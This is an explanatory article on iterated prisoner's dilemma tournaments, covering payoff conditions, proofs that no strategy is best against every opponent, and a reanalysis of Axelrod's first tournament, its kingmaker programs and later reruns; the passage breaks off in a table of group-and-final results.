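# Why no single strategy wins every iterated prisoner's dilemma tournament

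## The iterated prisoner's dilemma and how a tournament works

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the iterated version, the same two players play repeatedly and can react to each other's earlier moves. Since about 1980, researchers have run computer tournaments of the iterated game, in which programs play one another in pairs and the organiser ranks them by the points they collect. The best-known winner is Tit for Tat, a program that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Other programs have won other tournaments, partly because of the mathematics of the game and partly because of how each organiser sets up the contest.

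### One round

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which was interested in game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story, in which two accomplices sit in separate cells and each can confess or stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for a minor firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

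Tournaments use points in place of prison terms. The usual values are those in Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the book in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod described the first two well-known tournaments:

| Points to the row player | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

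Other numbers would work if they met two conditions. The first is that T > R > P > S. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is the better move in a single round whatever the other player does. But the same reasoning applies to both players, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

The second condition, 2R > T + S, matters only when the game repeats. It ensures that players earn more by cooperating every round than by taking turns exploiting each other. With the usual payoffs, taking turns gives each player 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5, while steady cooperation gives each player 3 per round.

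### Many rounds

Repeating the game is not enough to make cooperation rational. If both players know that the game lasts exactly 200 rounds, both should defect in round 200, because no later rounds remain for that choice to affect. Nothing they do in round 199 can prevent that defection, so they should defect in round 199 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so both should defect from round 1.

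The argument for defecting in every round requires a last round that the players know in advance. If another round may always follow, defecting now can mean scoring fewer points later. Axelrod writes w for the weight of the next round relative to the present one. In a tournament, it is simplest to read w as the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows. A player who scores one point per round then has an expected total of 1 + w + w² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − w).

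Against an opponent that plays Tit for Tat, when the probability w of another round is 0.9, cooperating throughout earns an average of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 points. Defecting throughout earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 14. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5 and 0 in turn, for an average total of 26.3, so cooperating is best. When w is 0.3, most matches end after a single round. Cooperating then earns an average of 4.3 points, always defecting 5.4 and alternating 5.5. The best way to play changes because the match is likely to be shorter, even though the opponent and payoffs are the same.

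A strategy is a rule that specifies a move, or a probability of each move, for every possible history of play. Five simple strategies recur throughout the literature.

- **Always Cooperate** and **Always Defect** ignore the opponent.
- **Tit for Tat** cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.
- **Grim** cooperates until the opponent defects once, and defects for ever after.
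- **Random** cooperates or defects with equal probability in each round.

### Playing them against each other

A match is a repeated game between two strategies. When Tit for Tat meets Always Defect, it cooperates in round 1 and the score is 0–5. Both then defect in every round and gain a point each time, so after 200 rounds the score is 199–204. Grim gets the same result against Always Defect, while Always Cooperate loses 0–1,000. When any two of Tit for Tat, Grim and Always Cooperate meet, both cooperate in every round and score 600 each.

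Tit for Tat and Grim play differently only against an opponent that mixes cooperation and defection. Suppose Random plays the same six moves, shown below, against each of them.

| Round | Random | Tit for Tat | Running score (Tit for Tat–Random) | Grim | Running score (Grim–Random) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3–3 | cooperates | 3–3 |
| 2 | defects | cooperates | 3–8 | cooperates | 3–8 |
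| 3 | defects | defects | 4–9 | defects | 4–9 |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | 9–9 | defects | 9–9 |
| 5 | cooperates | cooperates | 12–12 | defects | 14–9 |
| 6 | defects | cooperates | 12–17 | defects | 15–10 |

In round 5 Tit for Tat goes back to cooperating, which gains it nothing because Random's moves don't depend on its opponent's. Grim keeps defecting and scores more. Over 200 rounds the expected scores against Random are about 449 for Tit for Tat and 597 for Grim. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the score table of Axelrod's first tournament, which has 441 and 598 for these two pairings.

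Tit for Tat's trailing score in both of its matches is no accident. Rounds in which the players make the same move add equally to both scores, so only a lone defection can open a gap, and it always opens one of T − S, or 5 points. The final gap is therefore 5 times the difference between the two players' numbers of defections. But every defection by Tit for Tat answers one by the opponent in the round before. The opponent can be at most one defection ahead, which happens when it defects in the last round, and it can never be behind. So Tit for Tat either draws a match or loses it by exactly 5 points. (The proof assumes that programs make the moves they intend. An accidental defection by Tit for Tat has no earlier defection to answer, and with accidents it can come out ahead.)

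### How such a strategy can win a tournament

In a round-robin tournament, every strategy in the pool (the set of entrants) plays a match against every other. Organisers usually rank strategies by score, the points summed or averaged over all matches. They can also count match wins, the number of opponents a strategy outscored. Four of the five strategies above involve no chance, so a small table can show the results of a full tournament among those four, with 200 rounds per match.

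| Strategy | v. Always Cooperate | v. Always Defect | v. Tit for Tat | v. Grim | Total without own copy | Total with own copy | Match wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 600 | 0 | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 0 |
| Always Defect | 1,000 | 200 | 204 | 204 | 1,408 | 1,608 | 3 |
| Tit for Tat | 600 | 199 | 600 | 600 | 1,399 | 1,999 | 0 |
| Grim | 600 | 199 | 600 | 600 | 1,399 | 1,999 | 0 |

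If no strategy plays its own copy, Always Defect narrowly comes first. The result is the same in *Creating and running a simple tournament*, a worked example from the Axelrod-Python manual. Axelrod-Python is an open-source library of more than 200 strategies, with software for running tournaments among them. If each strategy also plays a match against a copy of itself, as in Axelrod's tournaments, Always Defect drops to last, even though it still wins all three of its matches against the other strategies. Tit for Tat and Grim tie for first without winning a match.

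Adding a fifth strategy can break the tie in favor of either Grim or Tit for Tat. If the matches against copies are kept and Random is added, Grim finishes first on average, with about 2,596 points to Tit for Tat's 2,448. If the fifth strategy is instead Suspicious Tit for Tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move, Tit for Tat wins with 2,499. Always Cooperate is second with 2,397, and Grim is third with 2,202. Grim falls behind because it responds to the opening defection by defecting for the rest of the match, which leaves both sides with 203 points. Tit for Tat and Suspicious Tit for Tat take turns defecting and score 500 each.

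So a strategy can finish first without beating anyone, if it scores well in most of its matches while its rivals score badly in some of theirs. Rankings by score and by match wins also differ in larger pools. In a tournament of 19 strategies that Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran in 2012, a version of Tit for Tat that sometimes forgives a defection came second on average score and 18th on match wins, according to Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments*.

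### Axelrod's question and his advice

Axelrod wanted to know how to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma well against opponents whose strategies are unknown. Existing research was little help because most laboratory experiments used people who were new to the game, and much of the theory studied altered games in which the dilemma disappears. He also could not borrow the method of chess, where a player can safely assume that the opponent will make the most damaging move. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, that assumption leads a player to defect, which provokes the opponent to defect too, and both do badly needlessly. He therefore invited people who had thought about the game to submit programs, and had the programs play each other.

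Tit for Tat finished first in both of Axelrod's tournaments. He attributed its success to four properties. It is nice, meaning it never defects first. It is retaliatory (he also says provocable), since it answers a defection at once. It is forgiving, since it returns to cooperation after a single punishment, and it is clear enough for an opponent to work out. He turned these findings into four rules for human players: do not envy the other player's score, never defect first, answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, and avoid being too clever.

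Axelrod's warning against envy came partly from his classroom. He had pairs of students play several dozen rounds as if each point were worth a dollar, and told them to ignore how their partner was doing, but they could not. Sooner or later one student defected to get ahead, the other retaliated, and both lost points. Axelrod thought players should instead compare their score with what someone else could have scored against the same opponent.

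Entries could be "too clever" in several ways. Some modeled the opponent but ignored how it would react to their own moves. Others followed rules so intricate that they looked random, which gave an opponent no reason to cooperate. Axelrod also counts Grim as too clever, because its threat of endless punishment is the strongest possible deterrent but rules out further cooperation with every opponent that would have backed down after one reprisal.

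Axelrod did not claim that this advice works in all conditions. The same book includes a proof that no strategy is best against every opponent when the future matters enough. Axelrod also says that the right amount of forgiveness depends on who else is playing, and that it pays to defect immediately when w is small enough. The advice describes what tends to work across many pools of strategies, and some parts of it are better supported than others. The case against cleverness is probably the weakest, because it is based on the clever programs that people happened to submit around 1980, and better ones might have been possible. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, a later study from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, examined 195 strategies and found that winners were nice and reciprocal but also clever and slightly envious.

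### What an organiser has to decide

Rapoport and colleagues point out that anyone designing a tournament makes separate decisions about its format, its measure of success and its contestants. They find it odd that Axelrod ranked strategies by points scored, since football leagues do not rank teams by goals scored and chess tournaments do not count captured pieces. One reply is that points are the whole object of this game and both players can do well together, whereas a goal in football is only a means of beating the other side. Axelrod's measure was still a choice, as was everything else in the middle column below.

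| Setting | Axelrod's first tournament | Some alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | 14 invited entries plus Random | open call; random draw from a library |
| Entrants' relations | separate entries | teams of programs that help one another |
| Information | report of a preliminary tournament, sent to most entrants | nothing; full results of an earlier tournament |
| Format | single round robin | groups followed by a final; knockout; evolving population |
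| Match against own copy | yes | no |
| Match length | exactly 200 rounds, announced | shorter or longer; random ending |
| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | 5, 3, 1, 0 | any values that meet the two conditions |
| Noise | none | a small chance of reversing each move |
| Measure of success | total points | match wins; share of a population |

With a random ending, the computer decides by chance after each round whether the match stops. Axelrod's second tournament used an ending probability of 0.00346, which gives a median length of 200 rounds. Players don't know which round will be the last, so they can't reason backward from it. Axelrod-Python's *Glossary* defines noise as the probability that the software swaps a strategy's chosen move for the opposite one. The strategy still follows its rule, but the opponent reacts to the swapped move.

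The effect of each tournament setting depends on the others. The match against a strategy's own copy decided the four-strategy tournament above, where it was one of each strategy's four matches. In Axelrod's pool of fifteen, it was one of fifteen.

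## Why no strategy is the best reply to every opponent

A strategy that is a best reply to every opponent would score as much as possible against each one it could meet. No strategy can do this, because it must choose its first move before seeing any of its opponent's moves.

### Two opponents that call for different openings

No opening move is best against both Grim and Always Defect. In a 200-round match with the usual payoffs, a player that always cooperates with Grim scores 600. A player that defects in round 1 gets 5 points, but Grim then defects for the other 199 rounds, and the player can get at most 1 point from each. Its total is at most 204, which is at least 396 points less than it would have scored by cooperating throughout. Against Always Defect, a player gets the best possible score, 200, by defecting in every round. If it cooperates in round 1, it gets nothing for that round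 and at most 199 points afterwards, so it scores at least 1 point less.

Every strategy must either cooperate or defect on its first move. If it cooperates, it can score at most 199 against Always Defect, and if it defects, it can score at most 204 against Grim. Each total is below the best possible score against that opponent, and later play cannot make up the difference. A strategy that tosses a coin for its first move therefore falls short of the best possible score, on average, against both.

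Mathieu and Delahaye (2017) give this argument in one sentence of *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They later restate it with Always Cooperate in place of Grim, but that version fails because defecting in every round is the best reply to both Always Cooperate and Always Defect. The proof needs an opponent whose later moves depend on what the player does first.

The two possible mistakes differ greatly in size. The table gives the best total a player can reach over 200 rounds after each opening. (Against Tit for Tat and Grim, the best total after a cooperative opening is 602, not 600, because the player can defect in the last round without being punished.)

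| Opponent | Best total after cooperating first | Best total after defecting first |
|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 199 | 200 |
| Always Cooperate | 998 | 1,000 |
| Random (expected) | 598.5 | 600 |
| Tit for Tat | 602 | 601 |
| Grim | 602 | 204 |

Here a player can lose at most 2 points by cooperating first but almost 400 by defecting first, which partly explains why nice strategies tend to do well. If every opponent is either Grim or Always Defect, and more than one in 397 is Grim, then cooperating until the opponent defects scores higher on average than always defecting.

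But the large loss comes entirely from Grim. A player who defects first against Tit for Tat and then cooperates loses only one point. The rules of the game also don't guarantee that the imbalance favours nice strategies, since someone could write a program that cooperates forever with players who defect first and punishes everyone else. Nice strategies benefit because people rarely submit such programs and quite often submit programs that punish defection.

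### How likely another round has to be

The same argument works for matches without a fixed last round. *The Emergence of Cooperation among Egoists* (Axelrod 1981) developed the theory for players who meet in pairs. The first proposition in Axelrod's 1984 book is that no strategy is best against every opponent if w, the probability of another round, is high enough. The proof again contrasts Always Defect with Grim, which Axelrod calls "permanent retaliation".

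How high w must be follows from comparing two totals. A player that always cooperates with Grim gets R in every round, for an expected total of R/(1 − w). A player that defects in round 1 gets T once and at most P in each later round, for a total of T + wP/(1 − w). Cooperating is better when

R/(1 − w) > T + wP/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w and collecting the terms in w gives

w > (T − R)/(T − P).

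With the usual payoffs the right-hand side is 2/4, or 1/2. The condition is the same for defecting in a later round, because as long as both sides have cooperated, the player faces the same choice as in the first. So whenever w is above 1/2, the best reply to Grim starts with cooperation and the best reply to Always Defect starts with defection, and no first move is best against both. A w of 1/2 means that matches last two rounds on average, so the condition is very easy to meet. In Axelrod's second tournament w was above 0.99.

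When w is below 1/2, Grim no longer deters defection, so it can't be used to prove that no strategy is best against every opponent. The proof works at lower values of w with a different opponent, called Toll here. Toll defects in round 1. If the player cooperated in that round, Toll cooperates in every later round, whatever the player does. If the player defected, Toll defects forever.

A player that cooperates first gets S in round 1 and can then defect against a cooperator for the rest of the match, for a total of S + wT/(1 − w). A player that defects first gets P in every round, or P/(1 − w). Paying the toll is worthwhile when

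w > (P − S)/(T − S),

which is 1/5 with the usual payoffs. At w = 0.3, for example, the two totals are about 2.14 and 1.43. Since Always Defect still calls for an opening defection, no strategy is best against both whenever w is above 1/5.

When w is 1/5 or less, the claim no longer holds and Always Defect becomes dominant, meaning that it scores at least as well as any alternative against every possible opponent. The first time another strategy cooperates, it gives up 1 point if the opponent defects in that round and 2 points if the opponent cooperates. In each later round it can score at most 5 points, while Always Defect would have scored at least 1, so it gains at most 4 points per round. The expected number of later rounds is w/(1 − w), which is at most 1/4, so the expected gain is at most 1 point and never exceeds the loss. Toll gives the largest gain this argument allows, and at exactly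 w = 1/5 the two ways of playing against it tie.

Matches of this kind last 1.25 rounds or less on average, so the exception covers only games that hardly repeat. When the match length is known, it covers only a single round, where defecting is dominant. In a two-round match against Toll, a player that cooperates and then defects gets 5 points, while one that defects twice gets 2.

Backward reasoning leads rational players to defect throughout a match of known length, but always defecting is not a dominant strategy, as Fortnow and Whang point out in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* (1994). The reasoning relies on the opponent having reasoned the same way, and someone entering a tournament has no grounds for assuming that about programs written by other people.

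No strategy is the best reply to every opponent even if players care only about their score relative to the opponent's. Always Defect can never lose a match, because no opponent can defect more often than it does, but it can draw matches that another strategy would have won. Over 200 rounds against Toll, it draws 200–200, while a player that cooperates once and then always defects wins 995–5. Toll is therefore a counterexample to Axelrod's claim, made in a note, that Always Defect would be the one dominant strategy under this measure for any value of w.

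### A score is an average over the pool

A program can win a tournament without being the best reply to every opponent. Only the total score counts, so it can do badly against some opponents if it does well enough against others. Axelrod describes the proper aim as the highest average score over all the strategies a player will meet. For any given pool and match length, some strategy achieves this, and which one does depends on how common each type of opponent is.

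Three strategies are enough to show how. Let x be the share of Always Defect in the pool, y the share of Always Cooperate and z the share of Tit for Tat, with n rounds in each match. Entrants also play their own copies, so every entrant faces the same mixture. The average scores per match are:

- Tit for Tat: x[S + (n − 1)P] + (y + z)nR
- Always Defect: x·nP + y·nT + z[T + (n − 1)P]

Subtracting the second from the first shows that Tit for Tat comes out ahead when

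z[(n − 1)(R − P) − (T − R)] > x(P − S) + y·n(T − R).

The left-hand side is what Tit for Tat gains by cooperating with its own kind, which Always Defect fails to do. On the right are the point that Tit for Tat loses in round 1 against each Always Defect, and the much larger sum that it gives up by not exploiting Always Cooperate. With 200 rounds and the usual payoffs, the condition becomes

396z > x + 400y.

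Other payoffs and match lengths change these numbers, sometimes enough to change the winner.

The coefficients matter more than they might seem to. Always Defect can make up most of the pool and still lose, because x has a coefficient of only 1. If nobody enters Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat needs a share of just over 1/397, the same fraction as in the example with Grim. Each Always Cooperate, on the other hand, offsets about one Tit for Tat. So the contest between Tit for Tat and Always Defect is decided largely by whether the cooperators that retaliate outnumber those that don't. (Grim counts towards z as well, since it gets the same results as Tit for Tat against all three strategies.)

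Two pools of ten entrants illustrate this. Each has five copies of Always Defect. The first also has four copies of Tit for Tat and one of Always Cooperate, while the second has one copy of Tit for Tat and four of Always Cooperate.

| Average score per match | Four Tit for Tat, one Always Cooperate | One Tit for Tat, four Always Cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 399.5 | 399.5 |
| Always Defect | 281.6 | 520.4 |
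| Always Cooperate | 300.0 | 300.0 |

In the first pool, 396z is 158.4 and x + 400y is 40.5, so Tit for Tat wins. In the second pool, 396z is 39.6 and x + 400y is 160.5, so Always Defect wins. Tit for Tat plays the same way and gets the same score in both pools. It drops from first place to second only because the second pool has more entrants that Always Defect can exploit.

If an organiser drew opponents with equal probability from all the deterministic rules for a 200-round match, the best strategy would be Always Defect. Such a draw is possible in principle because the number of rules is finite. After any sequence of moves, half of the rules that fit the play so far would cooperate next and half would defect, whatever the player had done. On average, opponents would therefore neither reward cooperation nor punish defection, which makes them equivalent to Random. Always Defect would score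 an expected 600 points per match, against about 449 for Tit for Tat.

An equal-weight average over every possible strategy therefore favors the one that came last in the four-strategy tournament in which entrants also played their own copies. Tit for Tat does well in pools that people have assembled because people write programs that respond to cooperation, a fact about the entrants that cannot be proved from the game itself. An organizer can reduce the weight of a few very high-scoring matches by ranking entrants on regret, the points each loses compared with the best score available against each opponent, but still has to choose the opponents. If the strategies' shares change over time as successful ones spread, it also matters whether the strategy that has taken over can resist newcomers, a property called evolutionary stability.

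### Learning an opponent's rule during the match

A program could spend some rounds working out its opponent's strategy and then switch to the best reply. This helps against many opponents, but getting some of the information means giving up points.

Grim and Always Cooperate make identical moves for as long as the player cooperates, but the best reply to Always Cooperate is to defect throughout, while the best reply to Grim is to cooperate until the last round. The player can tell them apart only by defecting, which ends cooperation for good if the opponent is Grim. Compared with cooperating throughout, a test in round 1 followed by the best continuation gains 400 points against Always Cooperate and loses 396 against Grim. Waiting until round 101 roughly halves both figures, to 200 and 196, so the ratio between them barely changes. The test is therefore worthwhile only if Always Cooperate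 is at least about as common as Grim, and the player has to judge that before it knows which opponent it faces.

Fortnow and Whang examine how far learning can go under the most favorable conditions. They consider infinitely long matches in which the payoff is the long-run average, so the payoffs from any finite number of experimental rounds don't affect it. They first consider opponents that are finite automata, programs with a fixed number of internal states. Tit for Tat and Grim each need only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Tit for Tat can always move from either state to the other, but Grim can never leave its defecting state.

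Fortnow and Whang restate Gilboa and Samet's earlier theorem that a single computable strategy is dominant against all automata that can get from any state to any other. Learning works against these automata because no mistake is permanent. To include automata like Grim, which they call "vengeful", Fortnow and Whang have to weaken the definition of success. They prove that some computable strategy is *eventually* dominant against all finite automata, meaning that after some initial period it does as well as any strategy that made the same moves during that period. A player that provokes Grim in round 1 and defects ever after meets this definition, because no other strategy that opened with defection can do better from then on. In a tournament, that player still scores 204 points against Grim instead of 600.

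Learning can also take too long. Fortnow and Whang prove that in the prisoner's dilemma the number of rounds needed to learn can grow exponentially with the number of states in the opponent's automaton. Their proof uses opponents with a password, which defect until the player has made one particular sequence of moves and then cooperate for as long as the player defects. Until the player finds the sequence, it sees only defection, so it can't tell how close it is.

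A nine-state automaton can defect until its opponent plays a particular sequence of eight moves, its password, and cooperate from then on. There are 256 possible passwords, but a 200-round match contains only 193 runs of eight consecutive moves. Any deterministic program will therefore miss the passwords of at least 63 of these automata, which will defect in all 200 rounds and hold it to 200 points or fewer. A player that opened with the right password and then always defected would score at least 960.

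Fortnow and Whang compare the iterated prisoner's dilemma with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice of heads or tails. A player who predicts the opponent correctly wins the round whichever side the opponent chooses, so the opponent has no way to reward or punish earlier moves. In matching pennies, a single strategy dominates all finite automata and needs only a polynomial number of rounds, which grows far more slowly than the number needed in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Rewards and punishments make cooperation possible in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but they also make an unknown opponent hard to learn.

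Two further results concern opponents that can be any reasonably fast program (one that runs in polynomial time). One such opponent has no optimal reply, even after an initial period, because the reward grows the longer the player waits, but a player that waits for ever gets nothing. Another has an optimal reply, but no computer program can score within a point per round of it in the long run. Both results depend on the match being infinite. In a match of 200 rounds, every opponent has a best reply, and the difficulty is that the player doesn't know which opponent it faces. Nachbar and Zame point out in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that every automaton has a best reply that is also an automaton. A general-purpose computer can always find one, but an automaton may not be able to.

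A related result, which is easy to apply too widely, concerns players who start with beliefs about the opponent's strategy, update them during the match and choose a best reply to them. In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, the economist John Nachbar (1996, final version 1997) proved that, in many repeated games, the range of strategies these players consider cannot simultaneously be suitably diverse, be learnable from play and contain a best reply to the players' own beliefs. In effect, each player ends up doing something the opponent had ruled out. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that the conflict disappears in many of these games if players need only be able to learn optimal play.

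The theorem does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because it assumes that neither player has a dominant move in the single round, and defection is dominant here. Nachbar (2003) generalises the theorem in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* and states that the repeated prisoner's dilemma escapes this form of inconsistency.

The 1996 paper also makes a simpler observation that does apply, which is that no forecasting method is accurate against every opponent. For any method, one can construct an opponent that cooperates whenever the forecast puts the probability of cooperation at one half or less, and defects otherwise, so the forecast is wrong by at least one half in every round. This limits what a player can predict, but bad predictions do not always lower a player's score. If an opponent played a fixed sequence of moves chosen to contradict every forecast a particular player makes, that player's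 best reply would still be to defect every time.

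## Axelrod's first tournament and how easily its winner changes

Axelrod invited entries in 1979 and received fourteen from psychologists, economists, mathematicians, a political scientist and a sociologist, most of whom had published on game theory. He added a program called Random, and the fifteen programs played a round robin for total points, with 200 rounds per match. Each program also played one match against a copy of itself. To reduce the effect of luck, he ran the round robin five times, for a total of 120,000 rounds. In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) presented the outcome as a "primer" on how to play the game well.

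| Place | Program | Average score per match | Match wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tit for Tat | 504.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500.4 | 11 |
| 3 | Nydegger | 485.5 | 1 |
| 4 | Grofman | 481.9 | 5 |
| 5 | Shubik | 480.7 | 3 |
| 6 | Stein and Rapoport | 477.8 | 10 |
| 7 | Friedman (Grim) | 473.4 | 5 |
| 8 | Davis | 471.8 | 4 |
| 9 | Graaskamp | 400.7 | 4 |
| 10 | Downing | 390.6 | 6 |
| 11 | Feld | 327.6 | 12 |
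| 12 | Joss | 304.4 | 12 |
| 13 | Tullock | 300.5 | 6 |
| 14 | Name withheld | 282.2 | 3 |
| 15 | Random | 276.3 | 1 |

The average scores are Axelrod's. The match wins are counted from the score matrix in his 1984 book. A strategy wins a match if it outscores its opponent on average over the five runs.

Anatol Rapoport, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, entered Tit for Tat. It finished 4 points per match ahead of the program by Nicholas Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, or 61 points over all fifteen matches. Most entrants already knew Tit for Tat was strong, because Axelrod had sent them a report of a preliminary tournament in which it came second. Many tried to improve on it, but every attempt scored less than the original. The longest program, with 77 statements to Tit for Tat's 4, finished last of the fourteen entries.

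### Nice programs and the rest

The eight programs Axelrod called "nice" took the first eight places. Six of them never defected unprovoked, and the other two did so only in the last two rounds. The lowest-scoring nice program averaged 472 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Each nice program played eight of its fifteen matches against nice programs, including a copy of itself, and scored about 600 points in each of those eight.

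Programs designed to score more than they would from steady cooperation usually scored much less. Johann Joss, a mathematician in Zurich, entered a version of Tit for Tat that defects 10% of the time after the opponent has cooperated. In one match that Axelrod prints move by move, Joss's program and Tit for Tat cooperate for five rounds, and then Joss's program defects in round 6. Tit for Tat defects in response in round 7, and the two take turns defecting until Joss's program makes a second random defection in round 25. After that, both defect in every round. Joss's program wins the match 241 to 236, but steady cooperation would have given each side 600.

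Axelrod calls these repeated retaliations echo effects. He thought many entrants had allowed for the opponent's retaliation but not for their own program's response to it, which could prolong the exchange of defections for the rest of the match.

### The two kingmakers

Niceness explains the gap between eighth and ninth place, but not which program came first. The nice programs' total scores in their eight matches with each other ranged only from 4,789 to 4,794. Their order therefore depended on their seven matches against programs that were not nice, and mostly on the two against the programs by Leslie Downing and James Graaskamp. Axelrod calls these two programs kingmakers because they placed low themselves but largely determined the order at the top.

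Downing's program keeps running estimates of how likely the opponent is to cooperate after the program cooperates and after the program defects. It then chooses whatever would score highest in the long run if those estimates were right. If the two estimates are about equal, the opponent seems unresponsive and defecting scores better. If the opponent mostly cooperates after cooperation and defects after defection, cooperating scores better.

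Both estimates start at one half, so Downing's program begins by treating every opponent as unresponsive and defects in the first two rounds. The rest of the match depends on how the opponent reacts. Tit for Tat and Downing's program each scored 597 in their match, which is consistent with both cooperating from round 4 on. Downing's program would defect in rounds 1 and 2 and cooperate in round 3, while Tit for Tat was still retaliating, so each would get 6 points from the first three rounds instead of 9. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program also got Downing's program to cooperate and scored 601 against it. The other six nice programs scored between 158 and 309 against it.

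Graaskamp's program plays Tit for Tat for 50 rounds, then defects in round 51 to test its opponent's response. By Axelrod's description, it checks whether the opponent is Tit for Tat and, if so, returns to cooperating. Against most other opponents it defects every 5 to 15 rounds, trying to gain points without provoking retaliation. Tit for Tat scored 597 against this program too, which is consistent with six rounds of alternating defections followed by mutual cooperation. No other nice program scored more than 433 against it. So Tit for Tat owed part of its success to an entrant who expected to meet it and wrote a program to recognise it.

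The next table shows how much these two opponents mattered. The totals are calculations from the score matrix in Axelrod's book. (Three cells differ in the reprint by Rapoport and colleagues.)

| Program | v. Graaskamp | v. Downing | Total | Total without Graaskamp | Total without Downing | Total without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 597 | 597 | **7,568** | 6,971 | 6,971 | 6,374 |
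| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 310 | 601 | 7,507 | **7,197** | 6,906 | 6,596 |
| Nydegger | 433 | 158 | 7,288 | 6,855 | **7,130** | **6,697** |
| Grofman | 376 | 309 | 7,228 | 6,852 | 6,919 | 6,543 |
| Shubik | 348 | 271 | 7,211 | 6,863 | 6,940 | 6,592 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 319 | 200 | 7,166 | 6,847 | 6,966 | 6,647 |
| Friedman (Grim) | 307 | 207 | 7,102 | 6,795 | 6,895 | 6,588 |
| Davis | 307 | 194 | 7,077 | 6,770 | 6,883 | 6,576 |

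Tideman and Chieruzzi would have won by 226 points if Graaskamp had not entered, and Rudy Nydegger would have won by 159 if Downing had not entered. Removing any one of the other twelve opponents leaves Tit for Tat in first place. But if Graaskamp and Downing are both removed, Tit for Tat drops to last of the eight nice programs, 169 points behind the seventh.

Tit for Tat drops that far because of its matches against Random and the anonymous entry, which also played more or less at random. It gains nothing by returning to cooperation against such opponents. It scored 800 points in those two matches combined, while Grim scored 1,087.

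### Programs that nobody entered

Axelrod found at least three other rules that would have beaten Tit for Tat in this pool. One was Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after the other player defects twice in a row. Axelrod had sent it to prospective contestants as a sample program to show them how to make an entry, and it would have won if anyone had submitted it.

Tit for Two Tats would have avoided most of the repeated retaliation that lowered Tit for Tat's score. Joss's program rarely makes two random defections in a row, so Tit for Two Tats would have left most of its defections unanswered. A calculation from the two programs' rules puts Tit for Two Tats' average score against Joss's program at about 510 points, compared with the 225 that Tit for Tat scored.

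Another of the three was Look Ahead, which had won the preliminary tournament and used a method taken from chess programs. The third was Downing's program with one change, an initial assumption that opponents were responsive. This version would have skipped the opening defections and, by Axelrod's account, won by a large margin.

These rules count against part of the lesson Axelrod drew. Neither Look Ahead nor the revised Downing program is simple, since each models the opponent or searches through possible lines of play. The clever programs in this tournament did badly, but one of them would have won if it hadn't made one wrong assumption. The evidence for forgiveness is better, at least in this pool, since Tit for Two Tats benefited from being more forgiving than the winner.

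### Running the tournament again

Nobody can rerun the original programs. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reports that Axelrod told the founder of the Axelrod-Python library he no longer had the source code from the first tournament. The library's developers therefore rewrote the entries from Axelrod's published descriptions, some of which are vague. For example, Axelrod only outlines how the anonymous entry adjusted its probability of cooperating every ten moves. The developers replaced it with a program that cooperates with a probability drawn from the range 30% to 70%.

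Axelrod-Python's *Running Axelrod’s First Tournament* plays the reconstructed programs against each other five times, as Axelrod did. The winner changes with the random seed, the number that determines all the random moves. Stein and Rapoport's program comes first and Tit for Tat fourth with one seed, Tit for Tat wins with another, and Grofman's program wins with a third. Knight (2019), in *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament*, used 500 repetitions to average out the effect of chance. Grofman's program came first, with about 505 points per match, and Tit for Tat came eighth.

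It is hard to know how much weight to give the new ranking. Luck has little influence on it, because the tournament was repeated 500 times. So either some reconstructed programs differ from the originals, or Axelrod's five runs happened to favour Tit for Tat. Knight considers both possible. Tit for Tat scored slightly less than expected against Random in 1980, so luck did not help it in that pairing. Differences between the programs seem the more likely explanation, especially since a small change in how a kingmaker responds could move a nice program by several places.

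In all four of these reruns, the same eight nice programs fill the first eight places.

### Groups followed by a final

Amnon Rapoport and colleagues kept Axelrod's scores but changed the format. (Rapoport had written the sixth-placed entry with William Stein.) They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five, added up each program's points within its group, and sent the three group winners to a final. They did this for all 756,756 possible divisions, breaking ties at random.

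| Program | Reached the final | Won the tournament | Share of its finals won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 41.4% | 30.0% | 72% |
| Stein and Rapoport | 39.9% | 24.8% | 62% |
| Tit for Tat | 42.1% | 11.0% | 26% |
| Nydegger | 41.5% | 10.2% | 25% |
| Grofman | 31.0% | 10.0% | 32% |

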